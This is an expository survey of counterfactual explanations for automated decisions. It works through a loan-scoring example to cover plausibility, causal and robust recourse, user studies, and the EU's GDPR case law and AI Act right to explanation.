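An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misclassify it, such as an image of a turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle. The search for one can use the same formula as the search for a counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues describe one well-known version as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also argue that the two are formally equivalent, and that the difference is whether the features mean anything to people, as income does and a single pixel does not.

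Freiesleben disagrees. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Given an image of a 3, a search could still find a similar image that the classifier labels as a 9, but that image would really be a 9. Freiesleben concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may or may not be. An adversarial example also need not be the closest one to the original input, as long as it is close enough to serve the attacker.

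The argument holds as a matter of definition, but in practice the search alone cannot establish whether its result is a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example, because that depends on the correct label. For a loan, the correct label might be whether the altered applicant would repay, which nobody knows because that applicant does not exist. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

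Freiesleben also explains why the problem is worse for images. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes are usually far apart. The closest input with a different output is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. A loan application has few features, and changing one of them often produces another realistic application.

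### Semifactuals

A semifactual explanation describes a changed input for which the output stays the same. The refused applicant might be told, "Even if your income were 11 higher, we would still refuse you." An increase of 12 would bring approval, so the semifactual and the counterfactual lie on opposite sides of the same decision boundary. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that alters the output, while a semifactual search looks for a large change that preserves it. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, define a good semifactual as one that changes a key feature as much as possible while keeping the output the same, the other features close to their original values, and the whole input plausible.

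Semifactuals can show that a feature matters less than a person thought. In one of Aryal and Keane's examples, a bank tells someone who asked for $70,000 that it would have refused them even $10,000. This suggests the amount was not the main obstacle, but it doesn't show what was.

Aryal and Keane therefore developed a method that also names a second feature whose contribution grows as the key feature changes. They found this pattern in 89% of about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from existing methods. People in their user study preferred the longer explanations. The lender's formula would not show this pattern, because changing the debt does not change how much income and missed payments contribute to the score.

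### Few changes, plausibility and diversity

A valid counterfactual close to the original can still be unhelpful. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, list four further requirements: a counterfactual should change few features, resemble the training data, alter only what a person can change, and respect causal relations between features. The last two matter most when someone acts on the explanation. Researchers also often want a set of counterfactuals to be diverse.

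Researchers call the number of changed features "sparsity", and it is easy to measure. The three single changes in the loan example each alter one feature, so they tie.

Plausibility is harder to measure, because it requires a model of what real cases look like. One approach estimates how common inputs like the counterfactual are. Another uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger value indicates an outlier. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also lists an "oracle score", which measures whether independently trained classifiers also assign the counterfactual to the new class.

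Diversity is a property of a set of counterfactuals, and a simple measure of it is the average distance between the set's members. For the three loan counterfactuals in the original units, this average is about 2.5. Three slightly different increases in income would score almost zero.

These demands conflict. The nearest counterfactual usually lies just across the decision boundary, while typical approved applicants may be well inside it. Suppose a typical approved applicant has an income of 55, no missed payments and a debt of 15. Matching that person would take three changes and a distance of 3.0, whereas removing the missed payment would take one change and a distance of 1.0. Changing only one feature can also produce an odd combination, such as an income of 52 without a large mortgage when nearly everyone with that income has one. The easiest way to make a set of counterfactuals more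 diverse is to add some that are further from the original.

Most methods handle the conflict by weighting each demand. *ACE* (2025) sums terms for distance, the number or size of changes, and plausibility. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies scores for validity, distance, plausibility and sparsity, so a zero on any of them rules a candidate out. But it also raises each score to a chosen power, and these powers act as weights among the remaining candidates. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) notes that weighted objectives are sensitive to how the weights are set, and calls the trade-off between closeness and plausibility the least resolved in this research.

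*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions, and none was best on every measure. Wachter's method and CADEX produced close counterfactuals, but these could fall in regions with little data. DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest features. PPCEF and C-CHVAE combined near-perfect validity with high plausibility.

PPCEF's result warrants some caution because PPCEF uses a normalising flow, a type of model that estimates how common an input is, and the benchmark measured plausibility with the same type of model. Two of the benchmark's developers had also helped develop PPCEF. The result may still be correct, but a different measure of plausibility would be a stronger test.

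### Realistic cases or a different model

Restricting the search is one way to get plausible counterfactuals. FACE follows paths through regions with many real cases. REVISE and C-CHVAE search among the codes of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into short codes and reconstructs realistic inputs from them. Markou and colleagues used census data with nine features to compare these methods with a random search from DiCE, a library that generates varied counterfactuals.

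| Method | Valid | Features changed | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 83% | 5.5 | 2.34 |
| REVISE | 54% | 5.5 | 1.05 |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 6.3 | 16.14 |
| DiCE, random search | 94% | 3.5 | 1.03 |

As expected, the restricted methods changed more features, but they did not score better on plausibility. The random search had the best outlier factor of the four methods. The measure may partly explain this, since Markou and colleagues describe comparing each counterfactual with other counterfactuals rather than with real people. A method could then score well by placing all its counterfactuals close together in an unrealistic region.

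Restricting the search to realistic cases can also hide faults in the model, which no such table shows. If the model would approve an absurd application very close to the applicant's own, this search will never find it. The plausible counterfactual is still valid, but a developer looking for faults would rather see the absurd one.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the model is trained. During training, the method repeatedly generates counterfactuals for the current model and compares them with real examples of the target class. It adjusts the weights to raise the model's score for the real examples and lower it for the counterfactuals, until the two become hard to tell apart. It also trains the model to keep the original label for unfinished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original input. Developers can mark features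 such as age as unchangeable, which should make the model rely on them less.

They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets, four of them synthetic. Implausibility fell by 15.6% on average when measured by distance from real members of the target class, and by 25.3% on a second measure that compares whole distributions. The first measure fell by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets and hardly changed on the fourth. With some features protected, the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual shrank by 18.5% on average. It shrank by 66% on one credit dataset but grew by 18% on another and by 35% on images of handwritten digits. The trained models also withstood adversarial attacks much better, and in most cases lost little accuracy on ordinary data.

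Average validity fell from 94% to 91% without protected features and from 89% to 83% with them. On the census data without protected features, it fell from 99% to 68%. The plausibility results cover only valid counterfactuals, so on datasets like this one, part of any improvement could come from losing the difficult cases. Altmeyer and colleagues, who write that "plausibility is costly", expected validity to fall because the training removes solutions that are close to the original input but implausible. They say that longer searches can raise validity.

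This kind of training would require the lender to adopt a new model, which might decide some applications differently. The new model cannot explain refusals already made with the old one. The lender would also still have to choose a distance measure, because the search for counterfactuals uses one.

### One best counterfactual or several

Freiesleben gives a reason to insist on the closest counterfactual. Suppose a woman is told that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and been a man, when the higher salary alone would have been enough. This explanation is valid, but it makes her gender look like a cause of the refusal, whereas the closest counterfactual would leave her gender out.

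This is a good argument against superfluous changes, but it does not show that there is one best counterfactual. The three single changes in the loan example contain nothing superfluous. The combination of raising income by 6 and cutting debt by 7.5 does not either, because neither change would be enough alone. A distance measure can rank these options, but the gender example gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another. Even under a fixed measure, two counterfactuals can be equally close, as Freiesleben acknowledges.

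Wachter and colleagues reply that several different counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the closest one. The closest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter, while a more distant one would be feasible. They suggest using the different solutions that the search finds from its random starting points. These are easy to collect but may not differ in ways that matter to the applicant.

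Showing several counterfactuals reduces the influence of the distance measure but does not remove it. Income and debt can be combined in endless ways to gain the missing 0.6 points, and with hundreds of features a full list would be far too long to read. The lender must still choose how many to show and which ones, and it could omit an embarrassing one without saying anything false.

A more general statement cannot always replace the list. Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can meet three conditions at once: it always provides an explanation, the explanation mentions only values that the applicant does not already have, and those values would change the decision whatever the other features were. For example, "no missed payments" is enough to change the decision for this applicant, but the lender would still refuse someone with the same income, no missed payments and a debt of 40. Nearly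 all existing methods give up the third condition, so their explanations hold only if the applicant's other details stay the same.

The lender can at least state the measure it used, for example, "Removing the missed payment is the smallest change if we count it as equal to 10,000 of debt." The applicant can examine that claim, and someone who finds debt easier to reduce can ask for a different weighting.

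## Whether a counterfactual still holds when a person acts on it

A refused applicant who learns that an income of 52 would have brought approval will probably take this as advice. Researchers use the word "recourse" for advice on what a person can do to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. A counterfactual explanation only describes a different application, and it makes good advice only if four more things are true:

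- The applicant can change the feature.
- Changing it leaves the other features as they were.
- The lender still uses the same model when the applicant returns.
- The change improves the real outcome (here, whether the applicant would repay) as well as the score.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that people easily overlook such assumptions and rarely justify them. A counterfactual can be bad advice even if it describes the model correctly, as Wachter and colleagues intend.

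### From features to actions

A person can't directly set their income to the value a counterfactual gives. Barocas and colleagues point out that they might change jobs, ask for a raise or work more hours, which take different amounts of time and effort. Suppose someone could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in their job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait. If they need the money now and can move to a better-paid job, income is the more useful feature to mention. A distance calculated from the training data does not distinguish these two situations.

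Some features are beyond anyone's control. When debt is measured in units of 10, the lender's nearest counterfactual removes the missed payment. The applicant can't undo a missed payment and can only wait for it to drop off the record.

Methods usually avoid recommending impossible changes by restricting the search for counterfactuals. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, separate features that cannot change, such as race, from those that can change but not directly, such as a credit score, and those that a person can act on, such as a bank balance. A search can also let a feature change in only one direction, so that age, for example, can only increase. In an example from German credit data in *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026), the method first told an applicant to change their age. With age fixed and few changes requested, it recommended a smaller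 loan over a shorter period.

Restrictions on counterfactuals remove impossible advice, but they do not show what is easiest for a particular person. Barocas and colleagues argue that to work that out, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, so respecting the applicant's autonomy would mean invading their privacy. A lender that guesses instead has a good deal of power and could, for example, base its advice on whichever interest rate earns it the most. Offering many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, lets applicants choose for themselves, but enough answers would reveal the model the lender wants to keep secret.

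Even a feasible change may be hard to make exactly. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed for five or more. Someone who follows advice to stay longer could stay too long and lose the advantage. The loan formula does not have this problem with income, because a higher income always raises the score.

### When one change brings others

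Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 52 but has to borrow 5 for a car to get there. The new score is

z = 0.05 × 52 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.04 × 25 − 1.0 = −0.2

The lender again refuses the applicant, who did exactly what the explanation described. With the extra debt, the applicant would have needed an income of 56.

Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with length of employment. Changing jobs raises income but resets the time spent with one employer. An applicant may not know that the lender counts this if the explanation lists only the features to change and not those that must stay the same. Side effects can also help. Someone who waits for a raise gains both income and time in the job, so they may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests.

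Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career. Karimi and colleagues developed a general method along these lines, now known as causal recourse. It searches over actions instead of altered inputs, uses a structural causal model to predict everything each action would change, and picks the action that leads to approval with the least effort.

In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance is at least $225,000. The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which gives $200,000. If the two features were independent, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + a personal amount. The calculation has three steps:

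1. Work out the personal amount from the applicant's actual figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The counterfactual asked for $25,000.

In other cases, ignoring side effects makes the advice fail. A counterfactual might tell rice farmers to move their paddy to higher ground, where lower temperatures could cancel the expected gain. Karimi and colleagues proved that changing the features that differ in a counterfactual will, in general, produce the input it describes only if those features don't affect others. Otherwise the person must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be expensive or impossible.

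Karimi and colleagues tried causal recourse on 50 people from the German credit data whom a model had classed as risky. Actions taken directly from counterfactuals required more effort than causal recourse, on average 39% more with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. A 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the counterfactual advice, but only one year under causal recourse if he also borrowed $800 less. These figures show how much effort causal knowledge could save if the causal model were right. The researchers estimated its equations by linear regression and did not follow anyone who acted on the advice.

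Causal recourse needs the true causal graph, which shows which features affect which, and the equations that describe those effects. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Karimi and colleagues admit that lenders rarely know all this, but reply that following an ordinary counterfactual also requires a causal assumption, namely that the features are independent or that people can hold them fixed without effort. This is a good reply, but lenders would still need the causal graph to use causal recourse.

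### Advice when several causal graphs fit the data

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* that several causal graphs usually fit the same data. In their mortgage example, savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving, and the data are consistent with both. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either graph.

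Li and colleagues propose one method that searches for the lowest-effort action that works under every candidate graph, and another that accepts an action if it works under a chosen share of them. Both methods fit a set of equations to each graph, simulate the action many times, and compare the model's average score with the approval threshold.

The stricter method often finds nothing to recommend. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 candidate graphs, it offered advice to 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. Requiring success under only 80% of the graphs raised the number who received advice to 436 but cut the number of successes to 184. The looser requirement allowed an action to fail under up to four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be among them. All 436 recommendations passed a second check against the fitted equations, so a lender running that check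 would not have detected the failures.

Relaxing the requirement worked better in a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs. When applicants could not change their savings directly, the strict method found advice for only 19 of 1,000 people. Accepting success under half of the graphs raised this to 202, and more people succeeded. When applicants could change their savings, both methods found advice for more than 90%. The actions open to a person can therefore matter more than the number of graphs. Li and colleagues could count true successes only because they generated the data themselves. They also always included the true graph among the candidates, which a real lender could not be sure of doing.

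### When the lender retrains the model

Now suppose that the applicant reaches an income of 52 without any new debt, but the lender has retrained its model in the meantime and the constant has moved from −1.0 to −1.2. The score is

z = 0.05 × 52 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.04 × 20 − 1.2 = −0.2

The shortfall is the same as with the car loan, but this time everything about the applicant went as planned. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, call such cases "unfortunate counterfactual events" and argue that a series of them would damage trust in lenders.

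Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations such as lenders agree by contract to grant the preferred outcome to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. Ferrario and Loi object that this leaves open what the contracts would look like and whether they would be workable for hundreds of customers. They also think it unrealistic to stop retraining, and suggest that lenders use their record of past counterfactuals when they retrain. Such a contract protects the applicant without making the advice harder to follow. But the lender bears the cost, and it may have raised its standards because it now expects more defaults.

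Advice can also stop working while the model stays the same. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) study people whose features change over time. If everyone's debts rose by 5 during the two years our applicant took to reach an income of 52, the original model would still refuse the applicant. In De Toni and colleagues' simulations, advice failed more often when the trend was stronger. This was true of causal methods too, even when they allowed for uncertainty about the applicant's features. The paper's own method takes the trend into account, but it needs a good forecast of how the features will change.

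### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining can change a decision even when nothing in the world has changed. Many models may fit the same data almost equally well, and statisticians call them the Rashomon set. Formally, it contains every model whose error, as measured in training, is within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable. Suppose the lender could have used either of these formulas:

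- Model A: 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.04 × debt − 1.0
- Model B: 0.04 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.04 × debt − 0.6

At an income of 40, the two models score each applicant identically. Their scores differ by only 0.1 at an income of 30 or 50, so they disagree only about people close to the decision boundary. If few past applicants were that close, the lender has little evidence for preferring one model. But a counterfactual search is designed to move people to the boundary. An income of 52 reaches it under model A, with a score of 0, but scores −0.12 under model B, which requires an income of 55.

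Reducing the debt by 15 works under both models because it leaves income at 40, where the models agree. Two pieces of advice that are equally valid today can therefore differ considerably in how likely they are to still work after the model changes.

### The price of a guarantee

Robust recourse is the change that takes the least effort among those valid for every model in a stated set. The table shows the income our applicant would need under different sets if they changed only their income.

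| Models for which the advice must work | Income needed |
|---|---|
| Current model | 52 |
| Models A and B | 55 |
| Current model with any constant from −1.2 to −1.0 | 56 |
| Weights and constant changed by at most 0.01 in total | 65 |
| Weights and constant each changed by at most 0.01 | 70.5 |

Changing the weight on income by 0.01 matters a lot when income is measured in dozens, so the changes in the last two rows are larger than they look. Like distance, the guarantee depends on the units used.

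*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) compares these two ways of limiting the change. The L1 norm limits the total change across all weights, as in the fourth row, and the L∞ norm limits the change to each weight separately, as in the fifth. Under an L1 limit, the worst change goes entirely to the weight of the feature with the largest value. The program therefore needs to consider only two altered models per feature, one with the weight raised and one with it lowered. It finds the best advice for each model and keeps the advice that requires the person to change least.

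Kyaw and colleagues proved that this gives the best possible answer for linear models and for those, such as logistic regression, that convert a linear score into a probability. They state the result for every L^p norm with finite p, but the argument works only for p = 1, the value used in their experiments. With p = 2, the worst change alters every weight whose feature is not zero.

They measure advice by its "price", a penalty for failing under the worst model plus a weighted distance from the original application. On a set of small-business loans, with logistic regression and the larger of two limits on model change, their method averaged 0.32. ROAR, an earlier method with no guarantee of finding the best answer, averaged 1.25 under the same limit. On the German credit data the gap was smaller, 0.85 against 1.03. Part of the high price of robustness in earlier work therefore came from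 searches that failed to find the best answer.

The L∞ limit raised the best price to 0.53 on the business loans and 1.12 on the German data. The L∞ set contains every model in the L1 set and many more, so the higher price comes with a stronger guarantee. With neural networks, the new method must first approximate the model by a linear one, and the proof no longer applies. It still had the lowest prices, but on the German data its lead over ROAR was sometimes as small as 0.01 (1.60 versus 1.61), and no method always succeeded against the worst model.

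A limit on the weights also covers models that predict badly, which no lender would adopt. Turbal and colleagues instead try to cover only the Rashomon set. They approximate it by an ellipsoid around the best model, longest in the directions where changing the weights does least harm to the fit. For a linear model with weights θ, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input x is

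θᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

Here H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The subtracted term is the safety margin, which is large for inputs whose predictions depend on weights that the data leave uncertain. Turbal and colleagues proved that for linear models, a larger ε always means a larger change for the applicant.

They tested the method with neural networks on the FICO credit data, choosing each counterfactual from real cases. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid under every model in a test set and, in brackets, the average distance from the original input.

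| Method | Retrained from new random starts | Random noise in the weights | Small deliberate changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 100% (3.5) | 100% (4.9) | 100% (5.1) |
| Interval Abstractions | 100% (4.0) | 100% (5.7) | 96% (5.7) |
| T:Rex | 83% (3.1) | 1% (3.1) | 0% (2.8) |

T:Rex's suggested changes were the smallest, but almost none of them passed the two harder tests. ElliCE's were smaller than those from Interval Abstractions and at least as robust. However, ElliCE's formal guarantee is narrower than these results suggest. For a neural network, the ellipsoid covers only the last layer of weights. It also covers only models that fit the existing data almost equally well, so an applicant has no guarantee if the economy changes and the lender fits its model to new data.

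### When applicants compete

Some lenders have a fixed amount to lend, so their threshold depends on who else applies. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two places and four applicants. The threshold is 0.51, and the two applicants who miss it raise their scores to about that level. In the next round they compete with two newcomers, one of whom scores higher than they do, so at least one of the original two fails again.

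Ceccon and colleagues look for durable recourse, meaning advice that stays valid for a chosen number of rounds. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. One part of their system learns which score to aim for, and another learns the easiest way to reach it. They train both in a simulation where applicants can give up, wait before reapplying or fail to make the recommended changes.

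When advice was based on the most recent threshold, only about 40% of those who carried it out and reapplied were accepted. The new method could raise this above 80%, but it did so by setting harder targets, which fewer people reached. Extending the guarantee from one round to five made the targets harder still. Adding a fixed safety margin to the most recent threshold also helped, but at high levels of reliability, fewer people managed to follow that advice than the new method's.

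These results come from simulations in which the features did not affect one another. They also show that, with a fixed number of places, the method succeeds partly by moving returning applicants ahead of new ones, a limit that better advice cannot remove.

### Better scores and better borrowers

An applicant could also lower the debt on the form by borrowing from a relative to pay off the bank. The score would rise, but the applicant would owe as much as before. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which changes the outcome the model is meant to predict.

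König and colleagues show why applicants, as well as the lender, should care about the difference. Suppose a company screens candidates for software jobs and learns that good ones tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It advises rejected candidates to get a degree or to be more active on GitHub. A degree teaches them something, but GitHub activity is easy to fake with a tool that makes automatic daily contributions. If many candidates respond to the advice this way, activity no longer indicates skill. When the company retrains its model on the new data, the model gives activity less weight, and the candidates who relied on it are rejected again.

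Causal recourse does not prevent this, because it still aims to change the model's output and may recommend changing a mere symptom of skill. König and colleagues recommend improvement-focused recourse, which looks for the action that takes the least effort and makes the person likely to be qualified. It recommends changing only causes of the outcome. In their experiments, advice from counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often stopped working after the model was retrained, while improvement-focused advice remained valid in a wide range of settings.

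Improvement-focused recourse again depends on causal knowledge, in this case of what makes people repay loans or do a job well. It may also require applicants to change more than they would need to for the model to approve them. It offers little to applicants whom the model refused by mistake, since they would have repaid the loan anyway and need grounds for contesting the decision.

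## Whether counterfactuals help people understand or contest a decision

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to give people advice, and also to help them understand why a decision was made and contest it. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. An applicant who has no hope of earning 52 may still learn something about the lender's model from hearing that an income of 52 would have been enough.

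### What it would take to show understanding

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output for new cases. Suppose the refused applicant has an income of 40, one missed payment and a debt of 20, and the lender correctly tells them, "If you had missed no payments, we would have approved your loan." The applicant could easily conclude that the lender approves everyone with no missed payments and refuses everyone else. The table compares this mistaken rule with the lender's formula.

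| Income | Missed payments | Debt | Score | Lender's decision | Prediction from the mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | Approve | Approve |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | −0.3 | Refuse | Approve |
| 60 | 1 | 20 | 0.4 | Approve | Refuse |

The only correct prediction is the one the explanation already stated. The applicant might still call the explanation clear and satisfying, so it would count as a success on a satisfaction questionnaire.

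A controlled study of understanding would show one group counterfactuals and another group either no explanation or a different kind. Both groups would predict the model's decisions on loan applications they had not seen. The second group is necessary because people can guess a lot about lending without any explanation. For example, most people would expect missed payments to count against an applicant.

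In principle, counterfactuals can convey a great deal about a simple model. Any three points that are not in a line determine a flat surface, such as the lender's decision boundary. Three counterfactuals lie exactly on that boundary: an income of 52, a debt of 5, and a clean record with an income of 36, each with the other details unchanged. Someone who knew that the formula was linear could work out the features' relative weights from these and then predict every decision. Few applicants would attempt this, and it would not work for a model whose boundary bends.

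### What people have rated

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, criticise most earlier research for judging counterfactuals by artificial measures, such as distance from the original input, which may overlook what users want. In their pilot study of 20 crowdworkers, participants' preferences matched the distance measure in only 64% of cases. After a second study, they built a model of how people choose between counterfactuals, which predicted preferences with 84% accuracy. The 64% figure is imprecise because the sample was small, but it supports the earlier point that a distance calculated from data is a poor guide to the effort a change would take.

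Another project, described in Domnich's *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (2025), had more than 200 people rate counterfactuals on qualities such as feasibility, completeness, complexity and trust. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used ratings of 30 scenarios to examine which of these qualities predict overall satisfaction and which a questionnaire could leave out. Domnich also trained language models to predict the ratings, which would make evaluation cheaper. But even a perfect prediction of satisfaction would not show whether people had understood the model.

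*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* covers 85 counterfactuals from three datasets. Each participant saw twelve of them in tables that highlighted the changed features, with a short description. Participants judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. The understandability question measures whether people think they understand, so the applicant with the mistaken rule would probably answer yes. Participants could read the plausibility question as asking either whether the explanation is convincing or whether the altered case is realistic.

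Studies like these partly address the complaint that researchers rely on computed measures, because people now judge the explanations. But they measure opinions, which can be a poor guide to what people know. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, how competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Ratings are better suited to choosing which of several valid counterfactuals to show.

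### Why a change that flips a decision need not show a mistake

Now suppose the applicant never missed a payment, and the lender would have approved the loan if the file had been correct. If the lender explains that a clean record would have brought approval, the applicant will see at once that the file is wrong. Wachter and colleagues had such cases in mind when they listed inaccurate input data among the possible grounds for contesting a decision, along with problematic inferences and other flaws in the algorithm's reasoning.

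The applicant was lucky that the explanation mentioned the missed payment. If the lender had measured debt in units of 20, the nearest counterfactual would have been a debt 15 lower instead. Even an explanation that mentions the payment does not show that the record is wrong, so the applicant has to supply the fact that exposes the mistake. Someone with an identical file who really had missed a payment would receive the same explanation, because the search uses only the model and the recorded values.

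Some errors are harder to find with counterfactuals. With an income of 35 instead of 40, the applicant would score −0.85. Correcting the record would raise the score to −0.05, which is still a refusal, and clearing the whole debt would also leave the applicant refused. A method that changes only one feature at a time could offer only one counterfactual, an income of 52. The applicant would hear only about income, even though the false entry accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. A plain list of the data the lender used would reveal the error in all these cases.

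Nearly every refusal has a counterfactual, whether or not the refusal was justified, because a counterfactual only requires some other application that the model would approve. To show that a decision was wrong, the applicant needs something outside the model, such as the true payment record, the law on discrimination, or evidence that they would have repaid the loan.

The same gap appears when the problem is the model itself. Domnich describes applicants who suspect a lender rejected them because of their nationality or gender, and suggests that a counterfactual about a small raise would draw their attention to changes they can make. This helps if the suspicion is unfounded. But a lender could raise the constant in the formula from −1.0 to −0.4 and subtract 0.6 from every woman's score. A woman with the applicant's figures would still score −0.6, while a man with the same figures would score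 0 and get the loan. The lender could still truthfully tell the woman that an income of 52 would have brought approval.

Counterfactuals designed for recourse can be unsuitable for contesting a decision. Recourse methods, which advise people on how to get a different outcome, usually hold gender and race fixed, so their counterfactuals cannot show that changing one of these features would change the decision. A woman who wants to contest a refusal as gender discrimination needs a counterfactual that changes only her recorded gender. Even that would not catch every case, since a model can also discriminate through features correlated with gender.

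The value of an explanation also depends on what happens after a challenge. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

- A person makes a new decision and ignores the algorithm.
- A person makes a new decision but takes into account the algorithm's assessment, the applicant's objections or both.
- A person checks the data and the processing, and the algorithm decides again.
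- The algorithm decides again without any human involvement.

In the first case, an explanation of the original decision has no practical effect on the new one. In the last two, correcting the false missed payment would get the loan approved. Running the biased lender's model again would repeat the discrimination unless someone changed the model.

### What the EU's highest court requires

The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this phrase meant a general overview of the system, not the reasons for a particular decision. They also found no explicit link in the regulation between the right to contest a decision and any right to an explanation. On that reading, a lender that provided counterfactuals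 would be doing more than the law requires.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a broader view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrets as a reason for not telling her more. The information she did receive suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

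The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated system worked and of the result it reached in their case. The right is mainly meant to let them express their point of view and contest the decision, a link between explanation and contestation that Wachter and colleagues had not found. The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that people can understand which of their personal data the system used. Because it must describe what was "actually applied", the explanation has to be what researchers call faithful, as well as convincing.

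According to the CJEU, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the company disclose its formula, the value it gave each of the customer's factors, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The CJEU did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement.

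Under the judgment, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible, for profiling of this kind, to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual, but the judgment permits such an explanation without requiring it, and does not mention the nearest alternative or any measure of distance. A single counterfactual also might not satisfy the rest of the judgment. "No missed payments" names only one of the lender's three features, so it does not tell the applicant that the lender also used their income and debt.

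The CJEU treated checking the data as separate from explaining the decision. The opening words of Article 15(1) entitle people to see their personal data and check that it is correct. The applicant whose record wrongly showed a missed payment could use this right to find the error even if the explanation never mentioned it. This separation seems right, because a counterfactual can easily miss a mistake in the record.

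Companies can still object to disclosure by citing trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would largely avoid this problem because each reveals so little about the algorithm, but three were enough to reveal the lender's whole decision boundary. Under the judgment, a company that considers the information protected must disclose it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with this requirement.

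### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to *Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right applies when the organisation bases the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

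Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer considered the model's score before refusing. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, concludes that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR explanation is available.

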